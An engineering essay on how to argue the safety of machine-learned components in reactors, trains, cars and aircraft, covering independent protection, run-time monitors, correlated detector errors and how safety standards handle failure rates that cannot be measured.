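Suppose a learned model controls the heating of a chemical reactor, and a relay circuit cuts the heating at a fixed temperature. The circuit works the same way whatever made the reactor too hot, so engineers can test it without understanding the model. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that the model then does not count as safety-related, provided that the circuit meets the integrity level the model would otherwise have needed. The model and the circuit must also be sufficiently independent. If both use the same thermometer and it sticks at a low value, the model will overheat the reactor and the circuit will not cut the heating.

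A learned controller can also raise the reliability required of the protection system. In the running example, with one demand in ten years, the protection needs a pfd of 10^-5. If the controller's mistakes add one demand a year, the required pfd falls to 9 × 10^-7, which is beyond SIL 4. If they add only one in a hundred years, the requirement hardly changes, but showing at 99% confidence that the rate is that low takes 460 plant-years without a demand caused by the controller. That is a long time for one plant but feasible for a large fleet, and it is far less than the 4.6 million plant-years needed without the protection.

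A learned model can instead serve as an extra layer of protection. If the relay circuit has a pfd of 10^-4, the model has to handle only nine in ten of the demands that the circuit misses. A test of 44 demands without a failure supports a pfd of 0.1 at 99% confidence. But those demands must be typical of the ones the circuit misses, which may be harder than ordinary demands.

If the analyst gives the model no credit, the calculation assumes that the model fails on every demand, so the conventional equipment has to reach 10^-5 alone. Nobody needs to measure the model's error rate, and retraining the model does not invalidate the calculation, as long as the model cannot cause demands or interfere with the protection. A railway could add a learned detector to a manually driven train on this basis, but could not remove the driver. It would also have to check that drivers still watch the line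 as carefully once they have the detector.

### Monitors and safe states

When a hazard has no simple limit that a relay could check, such as a maximum temperature, a monitor can look for signs that the model's answer is unreliable. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes "safety wrappers" that withhold a classifier's wrong answers. The rest of the system has to respond safely when it gets no answer, for example by braking.

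The monitor's average accuracy matters less than how often it reacts when the model is wrong. If the model misses 1% of encounters and the target is one in 10,000, the monitor must catch 99% of the misses. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 460 misses, all of them caught. Collecting that many takes about 46,000 encounters, the same number the zero-failure rule requires for a single component with a pfd of 10^-4. A monitor therefore makes the target easier to meet but doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate it, unless testers have another source of realistic misses.

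*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a bound on the probability that a monitor misjudges whether an input lies in the region where developers have verified the model. The bound has to be very tight to be useful, because if one input in a thousand lies outside the region, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 0.1% of the time.

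Unfamiliar inputs are particularly difficult to test for. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network may represent it the same way, and a monitor that relies on this representation will not flag it. Testers can leave some known kinds of object out of training and count how many of these objects the monitor flags. But the result predicts performance in service only if those kinds are representative of the new ones the system will encounter, which nobody can check before deployment.

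Making the monitor more sensitive also increases false alarms. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once every 1,000 hours and the model misses 1% of them, or one every 100,000 hours. If the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours, it will stop the train needlessly about 1,000 times for each miss it catches. The National Academies recommend responding to uncertainty less drastically, by slowing the vehicle and collecting more sensor data. Slowing a freight train from 120 to 40 km/h can cut its braking distance from 1.1 kilometres to about 120 metres, so the detector gets a closer view before the train has to start braking.

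### The freight-train study

Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska combined voting with fault detection in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. Each of their detector modules has two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other preferably using conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel finds one.

1. **Fault tree.** The module can miss an obstacle if both channels fail together, or if they disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly. The researchers assume that SIL 4 development has removed systematic faults from everything except the image recognition itself.
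2. **Tests for undetected obstacle classes.** They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's answer. For the conventional program, a class consists of images that follow the same path through the code. Testers then draw random obstacle images to look for any that fit no class.
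3. **Independence test.** For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, then looks for a connection between the two sets of pixels. If it finds one, the developers retrain or redesign the network.
4. **Markov model.** The researchers describe the module as a set of states with fixed rates of moving between them, and calculate its chance of missing an obstacle from the miss probabilities of its channels.
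5. **Three modules with a voter.** The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the line is clear.

The second step uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon at least once. With 100 equally common obstacle classes, it takes an average of about 519 images to see every class. The researchers then suppose that there is one more class, which the network cannot recognise, and calculate how many images the testers would need to draw to find it. If the testers draw that many and don't find a new class, they conclude that the list is complete.

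Gleirscher and colleagues propose this method because counting failures takes too many images when failures are rare. But to have a 99% chance of finding an unknown class that makes up one obstacle in 10,000, testers still need about 46,000 random images, the same number the zero-failure rule requires. The method can show which known classes the tests have covered, but it does not make a rare unknown class easier to find.

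From published results, the researchers conclude that neither kind of channel can currently achieve a miss probability below 0.02. They assume 0.04 for each, and the Markov model then gives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 for the module, with sensor and voter faults playing no significant role. Two obstacles or episodes of degraded images in 24 hours would then lead to about 1.3 × 10^-4 hazards per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10^-5, which does not follow from its own inputs, but the error does not affect its final result:

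hazard rate = 2/24 × 0.0016^3 = 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the target of 10^-7.

### The assumption behind the result

The hazard rate depends much more on the channels' independence than on their quality. If each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the same formula would give 8.3 × 10^-8 per hour, which would still meet the target. The formula multiplies the six miss probabilities together, so six poor detectors would seem excellent in combination.

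The test in the third step is weak evidence for this multiplication. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could find a connection between channels that are working well. Finding no connection in images that both channels classify correctly provides little evidence about the images they miss. For two channels, testers could count the joint misses. Independent channels that each miss 4% of encounters would jointly miss about 16 of 10,000, and testers would probably notice if the true figure were twice as high. The fifth step also requires the three modules to be independent of one another. The researchers specify different training and software to achieve this, but they present no measurements of joint failures.

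The study recognises fog, snow and sandstorms as shared causes of failure, but argues that a camera can detect its own degraded images, for instance when successive images are identical and show no shapes, and that at least one channel will raise an alarm. This is plausible for fog that hides everything, but less so for fog that leaves 300 metres of track visible and hides a person one kilometre ahead. If one in a thousand of the study's events were an obstacle in such fog, and all six channels missed it, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10^-5 per hour, more than 800 times the target.

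All the channels could fail to recognise an unusual obstacle in clear weather. If one obstacle in 10,000 were unrecognisable to every channel, the rate would be as high as 8.3 × 10^-6 per hour, about 80 times the target. Separate cameras, processors and power supplies would not help, because every part would be working as designed.

### Do different models fail on the same inputs?

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to reduce the hazard rate further. Measurements from road traffic indicate how independent such sensors are in practice. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column below is calculated from their results.

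| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The miss rates are high partly because a detection counts only if it locates the object accurately enough. Even so, at every distance, two detectors with physically different sensors failed together more often than independent ones would. Close to the car, the camera detector also missed a third of the objects that the lidar detector missed. The results are not broken down by weather, so they do not show how much fog or rain would add to the overlap.

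Models that share a camera can have more errors in common. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors in a driving simulator, counting false detections as well as misses. Two closely related models, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong on 14.5% of items. If their errors had been independent, at the same average rates, both would have been wrong on at most 3.6%. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.1% of items, compared with at most 3.9% under independence.

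Adding more models brought diminishing returns. The share of items that every model got wrong fell from 19.4% with one model to 9.6% with two, but only to 4.4% with five. Running a single model on images from five cameras mounted within 1.2 metres of each other reduced the share to 9.7%, about as much as adding a second model.

*FailBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of samples that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, and they conclude that the models mostly fail on different samples. But two independent models would reach 0.28 only if each were wrong about 44% of the time. For more accurate models, 0.28 means more shared errors than independence predicts.

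Language models often share errors too, although answering questions is a different task from detecting obstacles. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

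*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If obstacle detectors behave similarly, developers who improve every channel could also make the channels more alike.

### How shared errors limit the gain

Even a modest overlap can matter a lot when a calculation multiplies six probabilities. In every row below, each channel of the freight-train design misses 4% of encounters, and two encounters occur per day. The rows differ only in how the misses coincide.

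| How the misses coincide | A given pair both miss | All six miss | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.16% | 4.1 × 10^-9 | 3.4 × 10^-10 |
| 10% of encounters are harder: each channel misses 14.6% of these and 2.8% of the rest | 0.28% | 9.7 × 10^-7 | 8 × 10^-8 |
| 1% of encounters are much harder: each channel misses 39% of these and 3.6% of the rest | 0.28% | 3.5 × 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-6 |
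| 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats all six | 0.20% | 4 × 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-5 |

In the second and third rows, pairs of channels fail together about 1.8 times as often as independent ones would, the same ratio as in Cao and colleagues' data at close range. The design meets its target in the second row, but in the third its hazard rate is 30 times the target. The last row, which corresponds to a beta factor of only 1%, has less overlap between pairs than either of these, but its hazard rate is about 100,000 times the study's figure.

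Measuring pairs of channels therefore cannot establish how often all six fail together. Testers could measure joint failures directly, but the target allows only one hazard in about 830,000 encounters. Showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this target would take about 3.8 million independent encounters without a joint failure. At two encounters a day, one train would have to run for more than 5,000 years.

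### Run-time uncertainty estimates

Some monitors estimate the probability that the model's current answer is wrong. An uncertainty wrapper, for example, is a separate component that groups inputs by conditions such as rain or darkness and measures the model's error rate in each group on data not used to form the groups. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines a dependable estimate as a justified upper limit on the chance of error at a chosen confidence level.

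This limit applies to the group on average, and a particular image in the group may be much harder than the rest. The amount of data each group needs depends on the confidence level. At 99.99% confidence, 10,000 images without an error support a limit of about 9 × 10^-4, and a limit of 10^-4 requires about 92,000 images without an error. Dividing the conditions into more groups therefore makes the estimates more specific but requires more data overall.

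*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include run-time detection in a safety calculation. In its example, a model that recognises stop signs must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. If testing were the only evidence, the model would pass with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs. The researchers then add other evidence and other sources of error one at a time.

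| Added to the calculation | Highest miss rate that testing may leave possible |
|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions, where the model is assumed always to fail | 0.15% |
| The monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects most use outside Germany, the intended area | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

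In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. The calculation uses only 30%, the lower limit at 99.99% confidence, which relaxes the requirement on the model by a factor of about 1.4. To relax it tenfold, the lower limit would have to be 90% at the same confidence. Confidence in the combined result is slightly lower than in each part. If the miss rate and the detection rate each have a 0.01% chance of being outside their limits, the confidence that both are within them is at least 99.98%.

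Kläs and colleagues recommend using detectors for inputs outside the intended conditions, but they are sceptical about giving advanced ones numerical credit. Testers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms on normal inputs, but they cannot reliably estimate how often it misses the inputs it should catch, because they have no representative sample of such inputs. A satellite check that the car is in Germany is an exception, because engineers can estimate how often a car leaves the country and how reliably it determines its position.

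The example does not include the loss of availability, which could be considerable. Suppose a car meets ten stop signs a day and the model misses 0.2% of them. A monitor that catches 42.5% of these misses prevents one about every 118 days. If the car also passes 100 junctions a day without a stop sign, and the monitor gives a false warning at 1% of them, the car will slow down unnecessarily once a day. That is about 120 such slowdowns for each miss the monitor catches. This may be acceptable if the car only slows down, but not if it stops every time.

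More recent work updates the safety estimate as conditions change. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build a probability model from a fault tree and feed it current observations of the environment, with automated valet parking as their case study. *CUBICS* (2026) divides the conditions of use into situations, gives each component a safety guarantee for each situation, and updates the guarantees with evidence from operation. In ordinary fault trees, by contrast, engineers fix every probability during design, as *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) explains. A changing estimate lets a vehicle drive faster in good conditions and more cautiously in bad ones, but the system still has to recognise which situation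 it is in.

### When stopping is safe and when it is not

These designs work best when the system has a safe state and simple equipment can recognise the danger. The reactor with a relay circuit has both, because switching off the heating is safe and a thermometer can detect overheating. Developers can then use a complex model and retrain it often, because the safety argument depends on a circuit that engineers can test fully. False alarms still reduce production, but they do not create another serious danger.

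On a motorway, stopping can itself cause an accident. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a car in its lane once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a fatal collision from behind. The monitor would then cause 10^-7 deaths per hour, which equals the EU's entire indicative criterion for automated driving and leaves no allowance for the model's own mistakes. The supplier would have to include the risk of stopping in the calculation and find a less dangerous response, such as slowing gradually and leaving the lane.

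An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if a monitor rejects the output of a learned flight controller, another controller has to take over. Kläs and colleagues mention such a backup, a second channel that is less effective but proven safe. If the handover happens once in 1,000 flight hours and any failure of the backup would be catastrophic, the backup may fail in at most one handover in a million to keep the rate of catastrophic failures within 10^-9 per flight hour. The strict requirement now applies to the backup, so this design makes sense only if the backup is simple enough for someone to show that it meets this requirement.

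A freight train can usually stop safely on open track, but often only the learned model can detect the need to stop. A simple distance sensor may not distinguish a person on the track from a signal post beside it. A second learned detector can detect the person but may fail in the same cases as the first. The railway can also reduce encounters with obstacles by fencing the line or closing level crossings, or run the train slowly enough to stop in time when a simple short-range sensor detects an obstacle.

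## What standards accept when a failure rate cannot be measured

Suppliers of conventional safety software seldom measure its failure rate. They follow the development methods prescribed for its safety integrity level (SIL), an assessor checks their work, and the software counts as reliable enough for that level. Several of these methods provide little evidence about a learned model. Standards committees are working out what should replace them, and engineers disagree about whether the model should have a numerical target of its own.

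### Methods in place of a measured rate

IEC 61508 lists development methods in tables, with a column for each SIL. It recommends static analysis, in which a tool searches a program for errors without running it, at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 upwards. It highly recommends formal methods, which describe the software mathematically, only at SIL 4. A supplier who leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify the choice. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, similarly sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, none of which is a failure rate. For 30 of them, somebody other than the developer has to confirm the result.

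The numerical target still applies to the hardware. Suppose a function may fail dangerously at most 10^-7 times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. If the supplier calculates 6 × 10^-8 per hour from component data and has followed the SIL 3 methods for the software, the function passes. The calculation leaves out software failures, which amounts to assuming that the software never fails dangerously. If a software design fault caused one dangerous failure per million hours, the true rate would be more than ten times the limit, but the calculated rate would still be 6 × 10^-8.

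### The British nuclear procedure

Under ONR's approach, a company claims one probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the whole computer-based system, including its software. The company justifies the software's contribution with evidence about the software's complexity, development, testing and operating experience. The pfd it can claim depends on the system's safety class, which runs from 1 for the most important systems to 3.

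| Safety class | Methods initially expected | pfd initially accepted | Best pfd accepted with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10^-2 | 10^-3 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10^-1 | 10^-2 |

The initial figures are all at the least demanding end of the corresponding SIL band. A company that only follows the SIL 2 methods, for example, can claim no better than 10^-2. To claim 10^-2 for a class 3 system, it might apply all the SIL 1 methods and some of the SIL 2 methods. No formula determines how many extra methods are enough, so the inspector has to judge.

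The evidence has two parts. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers worked to a high standard from specification to finished installation. They should have followed recognised standards, run a quality management system and tested every function. For class 1 systems, ONR also expects somebody to translate the machine code back into a form that engineers can compare with the specification. The complete system should then run on site for a long period, such as a year, before the plant starts work with radioactive material.

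The second part is independent confidence building. A team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with methods the developers did not use. If the developers used one static analysis tool, for example, the team should use another. The team should normally wait for the final version, because findings about an earlier version might not apply to it. Statistical testing can belong to either part.

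If the independent team finds many faults, ONR expects the company to re-examine its production process as well as correcting them, and then to repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. This is because other faults are likely to remain. If the team's tool detects about half of all faults of a certain kind and finds 20, about 20 more probably remain, and the process that let them through may have let through other kinds as well. A company that already knows of a weakness in its process has to compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness, and it cannot also count that work as independent confidence building.

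In the running example, with one demand in ten years, a primary system with a pfd of 10^-3 and a hardware secondary with a pfd of 10^-2 meet the required 10^-5 if they fail independently. Under this procedure, a strong case could support a claim of 10^-3 for a conventional computer-based primary in class 2. If nobody could make such a case for a learned model, ONR's default claim of about 0.3 would apply. The claimed pfd for the pair would then be 3 × 10^-3, or 300 times the requirement, even if the model was very good.

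ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) keeps both parts but describes them more briefly. "Production excellence" becomes "a good production approach", and independent assessment is still included, with its extent depending on the reliability claimed. The 2014 principles highly recommend statistical testing, but the draft principle for programmable systems does not mention it. The omission may matter little in practice, because inspectors also use a separate, more detailed guide, which is due for review in December 2026.

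### Do the methods deliver the reliability?

The main objection to integrity levels is that very few data connect the prescribed methods with achieved failure rates. John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, made this point in a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* The existing findings are not always encouraging. British analysts who examined software for the C-130J military transport aircraft found no clear difference in anomaly density between programs developed to aviation's strictest level and those developed to the next level down.

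Confirming with 95% confidence that a system meets the upper limit of SIL 4 would take about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, and few products run that long without changes. Companies that use the strictest methods may also have more experienced staff and simpler designs, so even a perfect service record would not show which of these factors prevented failures.

Defenders of the methods reply that each one targets a known cause of failure. Static analysis, for example, can flag an unprotected number conversion like the one that led to the loss of the first Ariane 5. Anomalies in code are also a poor measure of danger, because many never cause a failure. And software developed under aviation's process standards has an impressive safety record.

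This is a good reason to use the methods, but it does not justify claiming a tenfold improvement in reliability for each step up in SIL. The objection applies less to ONR's procedure, which also requires an examination of the actual product and allows no claim better than 10^-4, however good the process was. The objection is much stronger for a learned model, because the service record that supports the methods comes from conventional software, and developers train neural networks with different methods.

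### What the methods miss in a trained model

The program that runs a neural network may be only a few thousand lines long. It multiplies the inputs by the network's parameters, adds the results and repeats this for each layer. What the network recognises depends on the parameters, which may number in the millions.

A code reviewer can check the multiplication but cannot tell whether a parameter of 0.0173 should have been 0.0181. Static analysis can show that the program never divides by zero, but not that the network will recognise a fallen tree. Test coverage is almost meaningless, because a simple network executes the same lines for every image, so testing it on one picture of an empty track can give 100% line coverage. Covering every path would be impossible, because a network with 1,000 units that can each be on or off has up to 2^1000, or about 10^301, combinations.

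Tracing requirements to code also fails for learned models. An engineer can point to the lines of a conventional braking program that implement "brake if the obstacle is closer than 50 metres", but no identifiable group of parameters in a learned model implements "detect every pedestrian". That requirement is also vague, because it does not specify whether a person in a wheelchair, or one half hidden by a sign, counts as a pedestrian.

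The standards bodies ISO and IEC assessed the methods in IEC 61508 one by one in technical report TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table gives some of ISO and IEC's assessments.

| Method | Assessment in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Suitable programming language and coding standards | Usable for the supporting software, very difficult for the model |
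| Tracing safety requirements to software requirements | Usable, but sometimes hard because nobody can list every case the model must handle |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly possible for the whole application |
| Software that keeps no record of earlier inputs | Not appropriate |
| Diverse monitoring | Usable, with attention to differences in training data as well as in software |
| Probabilistic testing | Usable, with a defined target probability and test set |
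| Analysing the impact of changes | Usable, with the events that would lead to a change planned in advance |

Test methods for conventional software can be used on neural networks, but they may be less informative there. Testers of conventional software often divide the inputs into groups and test a few values from each, assuming the program treats the rest of the group the same way. They can also group images of pedestrians, but a network that detects one pedestrian in a red coat may miss another.

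The difficulty also depends on how the requirement is written. TR 5469 mentions standards for person-detecting equipment that specify what a certain number of pixels or measurements must return, within a tolerance. Engineers can trace that requirement whatever technology they use, but the difficult question is then whether the specified pixels correspond to a person.

### Data requirements, robustness tests and monitoring

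Since the data largely determine a model's behaviour, one alternative to reviewing code is to set requirements for the data. A railway might require images of obstacles in five kinds of weather, at four distances and in three kinds of light, with 500 separate encounters for each of the 60 combinations. A reviewer can easily check whether the data meet this requirement. But 500 encounters are far too few to show that the miss rate is as low as 10^-4 for any one combination, and the requirement covers only conditions that somebody thought of.

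The training process also needs checking. TR 5469 suggests adapting a technique from production lines, in which engineers list how each step could go wrong and what would follow. For example, labellers might confuse two kinds of object, or the team might discard blurred images that resemble the view in heavy rain. The training software is another weak point because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, developers typically use uncertified commercial tools for training, although a certified tool exists for converting a trained model into the form that runs in service.

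Robustness tests do for learned models some of what static analysis does for ordinary code. Testers change an image's brightness, add noise or shift it by a few pixels, then check that the model's answer stays the same. These tests can reveal a fragile model, but altering each image in many ways adds no new scenes, so they cannot show how the model will respond to scenes unlike those in the test images.

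Monitoring a system in use checks whether the assumptions behind its safety argument remain true. For example, the detector described earlier misses more obstacles in fog, and it exceeds its overall limit once more than about 9% of encounters are in fog. A railway could record that share and restrict the trains well before it reached 9%. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. They are useful for known assumptions, but an unknown weakness may first show up in an accident or a near miss.

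None of these replacements has an established pass mark. For example, researchers have proposed measuring the share of a network's units that a test set activates, but nobody has shown what share would be enough to consider an obstacle detector safe.

### General standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used, which determines its usage level, and by how well engineers can assess it.

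| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automated decisions in a safety-related system | Obstacle detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | Diagnosing faults in a sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automated decisions | Tool that generates or checks a design |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controller that changes how often the protection has to act |
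| D | Separated from the safety function so that it cannot affect it | Passenger information on an isolated computer |

The answer to the second question is one of three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula with a few parameters. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no such methods are known. At usage levels A to C, TR 5469 therefore gives no way to accept Class III AI, and it considers only models that do not learn during operation. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the separation provides the protection.

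The classification helps most with the easy cases. A learned heating controller behind an independent relay circuit is at level C, so the analyst can concentrate on how many extra demands it places on that circuit. An obstacle detector at level A1 is harder because the outcome depends on whether it belongs to Class II or Class III. TR 5469 notes that deep learning models are likely to belong to one of these two classes, but the supplier has to establish which one. To do that, the supplier still has to solve the original problem of showing that the available methods reduce the risk enough.

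ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), sets no failure rate for the model. A system must be equally safe with or without AI, and the supplier's argument has to be consistent with a general criterion such as ALARP, minimum endogenous mortality, "globally at least as good" or a positive risk balance (less harm than human operators cause). As a technical report, it contains information rather than requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with it as they would with IEC 61508. A British catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026.

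Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the German project entry for the first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, they will cover processes, methods, techniques and architectures for AI inside a safety function, for conventional protection around AI, and for AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use them alongside existing safety standards, which would presumably still set any numerical target. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. Comments on the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026.

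The established edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists AI only as a way to correct faults while a system runs, and advises against this use at SIL 2 and above. The entry does not cover a model that performs the safety function itself, so a supplier of a learned obstacle detector will find no suitable methods there. TR 5469 reported in 2024 that the entry was under review for a future edition.

In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, advises practitioners who need an answer sooner to build their own argument. The guidance organises the evidence under ten "pillars", which include hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. The IET warns that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law, and it recommends a precautionary approach where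 the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is high.

### Road vehicles and aviation

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers accidents in which a car's equipment works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as when a camera system brakes for a shadow. The manufacturer looks for conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduces the known dangers and then searches for unknown ones, for instance through long road tests. The manufacturer also sets a criterion for the remaining risk.

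That criterion can be a number, and the standard shows how to convert it into a limit on the dangerous behaviour. Suppose false braking may cause at most 10^-8 injuries per hour. If another car is close behind in one case out of ten, one in ten of those drivers cannot stop in time, and one in ten of the resulting collisions injures somebody, then false braking may occur at most 10^-5 times per hour. A tolerable hazard rate is calculated the same way. Confirming at 95% confidence that the system meets this limit takes 300,000 hours of driving without a false braking event, which is feasible for a test fleet.

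The resulting limit applies to the car's behaviour. The EU's indicative figure for automated driving likewise limits deaths from the whole system rather than errors by its models. A manufacturer still has to work out what such a limit implies for the model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, provides a process for this but does not prescribe an error rate. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI system, manages the data through their own life cycle, analyses possible errors, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. ISO has also begun an 8800 series, whose first part will define the vocabulary.

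Aviation regulators also focus on the development process. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The paper proposes "learning assurance", in which the applicant defines the operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, controls the training and verifies the finished model. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

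One of the concept paper's objectives asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds. As the handwritten-digit example showed, such a bound can be correct but too loose to be useful, so an applicant may need a tighter bound or separate test data. The tolerable frequency of catastrophic failures, 10^-9 per flight hour, still applies to the aircraft's systems.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. Drafts concentrate on models that developers train on labelled data and freeze before service. Freezing the model makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the model under test is the one that will fly. Like DO-178C, the standard is meant to establish how carefully a team developed the product, and it requires more care when the consequences of failure are worse.

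### Railways and nuclear power

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the European railway software standard in 2023. Both assign methods to integrity levels without setting a failure rate for software. The numerical requirement, such as 10^-7 false "no obstacle" reports per hour, applies to the function, and railways have no agreed way to show that a learned detector meets it.

German researchers tried to fill this gap through safe.trAIn, a Siemens-led project on driverless regional trains. One of the project's methods starts with a list of known weaknesses of learned models, such as unrepresentative data or sensitivity to small changes. For each weakness, engineers write checkable requirements and then collect evidence that the model meets them. An assessor can inspect the requirements and the evidence, but meeting every requirement does not establish a hazard rate. The list could also be incomplete,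 and an unidentified weakness would have no requirement.

In British nuclear power, the ordinary rules for computer-based systems apply to learned models because they run on computers. ONR expects an especially thorough demonstration of any new or unproven checking technique before a company relies on it, which would affect most methods for verifying neural networks. ONR's draft principles call for reliability claims to allow for novelty and uncertainty, and they prohibit changes to a safety system's logic or data except through secure maintenance arrangements. A model that kept learning in service would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition.

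The draft gives explicit guidance on a different use of AI, writing the safety case itself. The owner has to check that the generated material is suitable and tell the reader if AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. This does not help a company that wants to put a learned model in a protection system. In September 2024, ONR and the nuclear regulators of Canada and the United States published joint principles on the broader question of using AI in nuclear systems. The regulators advise companies to start from existing safety engineering and to design the rest of the system to limit the consequences if the AI fails, but the principles include no failure rate for the model.

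### Should the model have its own target?

Some safety engineers want to derive a numerical target for the model and then apply ALARP. They start from a criterion for the whole system, such as causing no more harm than a human operator, and work out how often the model may make a particular dangerous error. They then test the finished model on data not used to build it, until they can claim at a chosen confidence level that the error rate meets the target. The stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues, described earlier, uses this kind of target.

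The target and ALARP correct each other's weaknesses. A model that missed one stop sign in 200 might be too dangerous to use, but ALARP alone could not rule it out if it were the best that anyone could reasonably build. If a model missed half as many obstacles as its target allows, the target alone would let its developers stop there, but ALARP would require a few more weeks of recordings at night if those would halve the number again.

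The two claims also need different evidence. Careful choices of data, network design and training settings show that the developers did what was reasonably practicable, but the error rate has to come from the final test, which does not improve the model. Since most quality measures have no agreed pass mark, developers can track how much each further step improves the model and stop when the gains no longer justify the effort.

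Other engineers would set numerical limits only for the whole system, on accidents or on hazards such as false "no obstacle" reports, and argue in words that the model is adequate for its part. *AMLAS*, guidance that University of York researchers published in 2021, gives a structure for such an argument, from safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment. The argument still includes measurements, such as the share of pedestrians the model finds at each distance. Engineers use these as evidence that the model meets a requirement, not as failure probabilities in a fault tree.

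This approach has a precedent in conventional software. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on engineering evidence, supported by statistical testing, and cites a nuclear standard that describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure". The argument against giving a model its own failure rate is stronger than it was for conventional programs, because a model's error rate changes with the weather and the route, and converting it from a rate per image to a rate per hour can change the result by many powers of ten.

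Each side can accuse the other of hiding uncertainty. Critics of a numerical target can object that its confidence level covers only random variation in the sample. Suppose a detector handles 46,000 test encounters without a miss, which supports a miss rate of at most 10^-4 at 99% confidence. An assessor might also see a 5% chance that the test data left out a kind of obstacle that the detector never recognises and that makes up one encounter in 1,000. The chance that the true miss rate was ten times the target would then be at least 5%, but the test report would still show 99% confidence.

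Engineers can include such doubts in the calculation, as Kläs and colleagues did for wrong labels and for use outside the intended area. An assessor can then see each assumption and how much it matters. But the figure for an unknown kind of obstacle would be a guess. ALARP does not solve this problem, because developers who measure progress on the same incomplete collection will see the gains level off and conclude that they have done enough.

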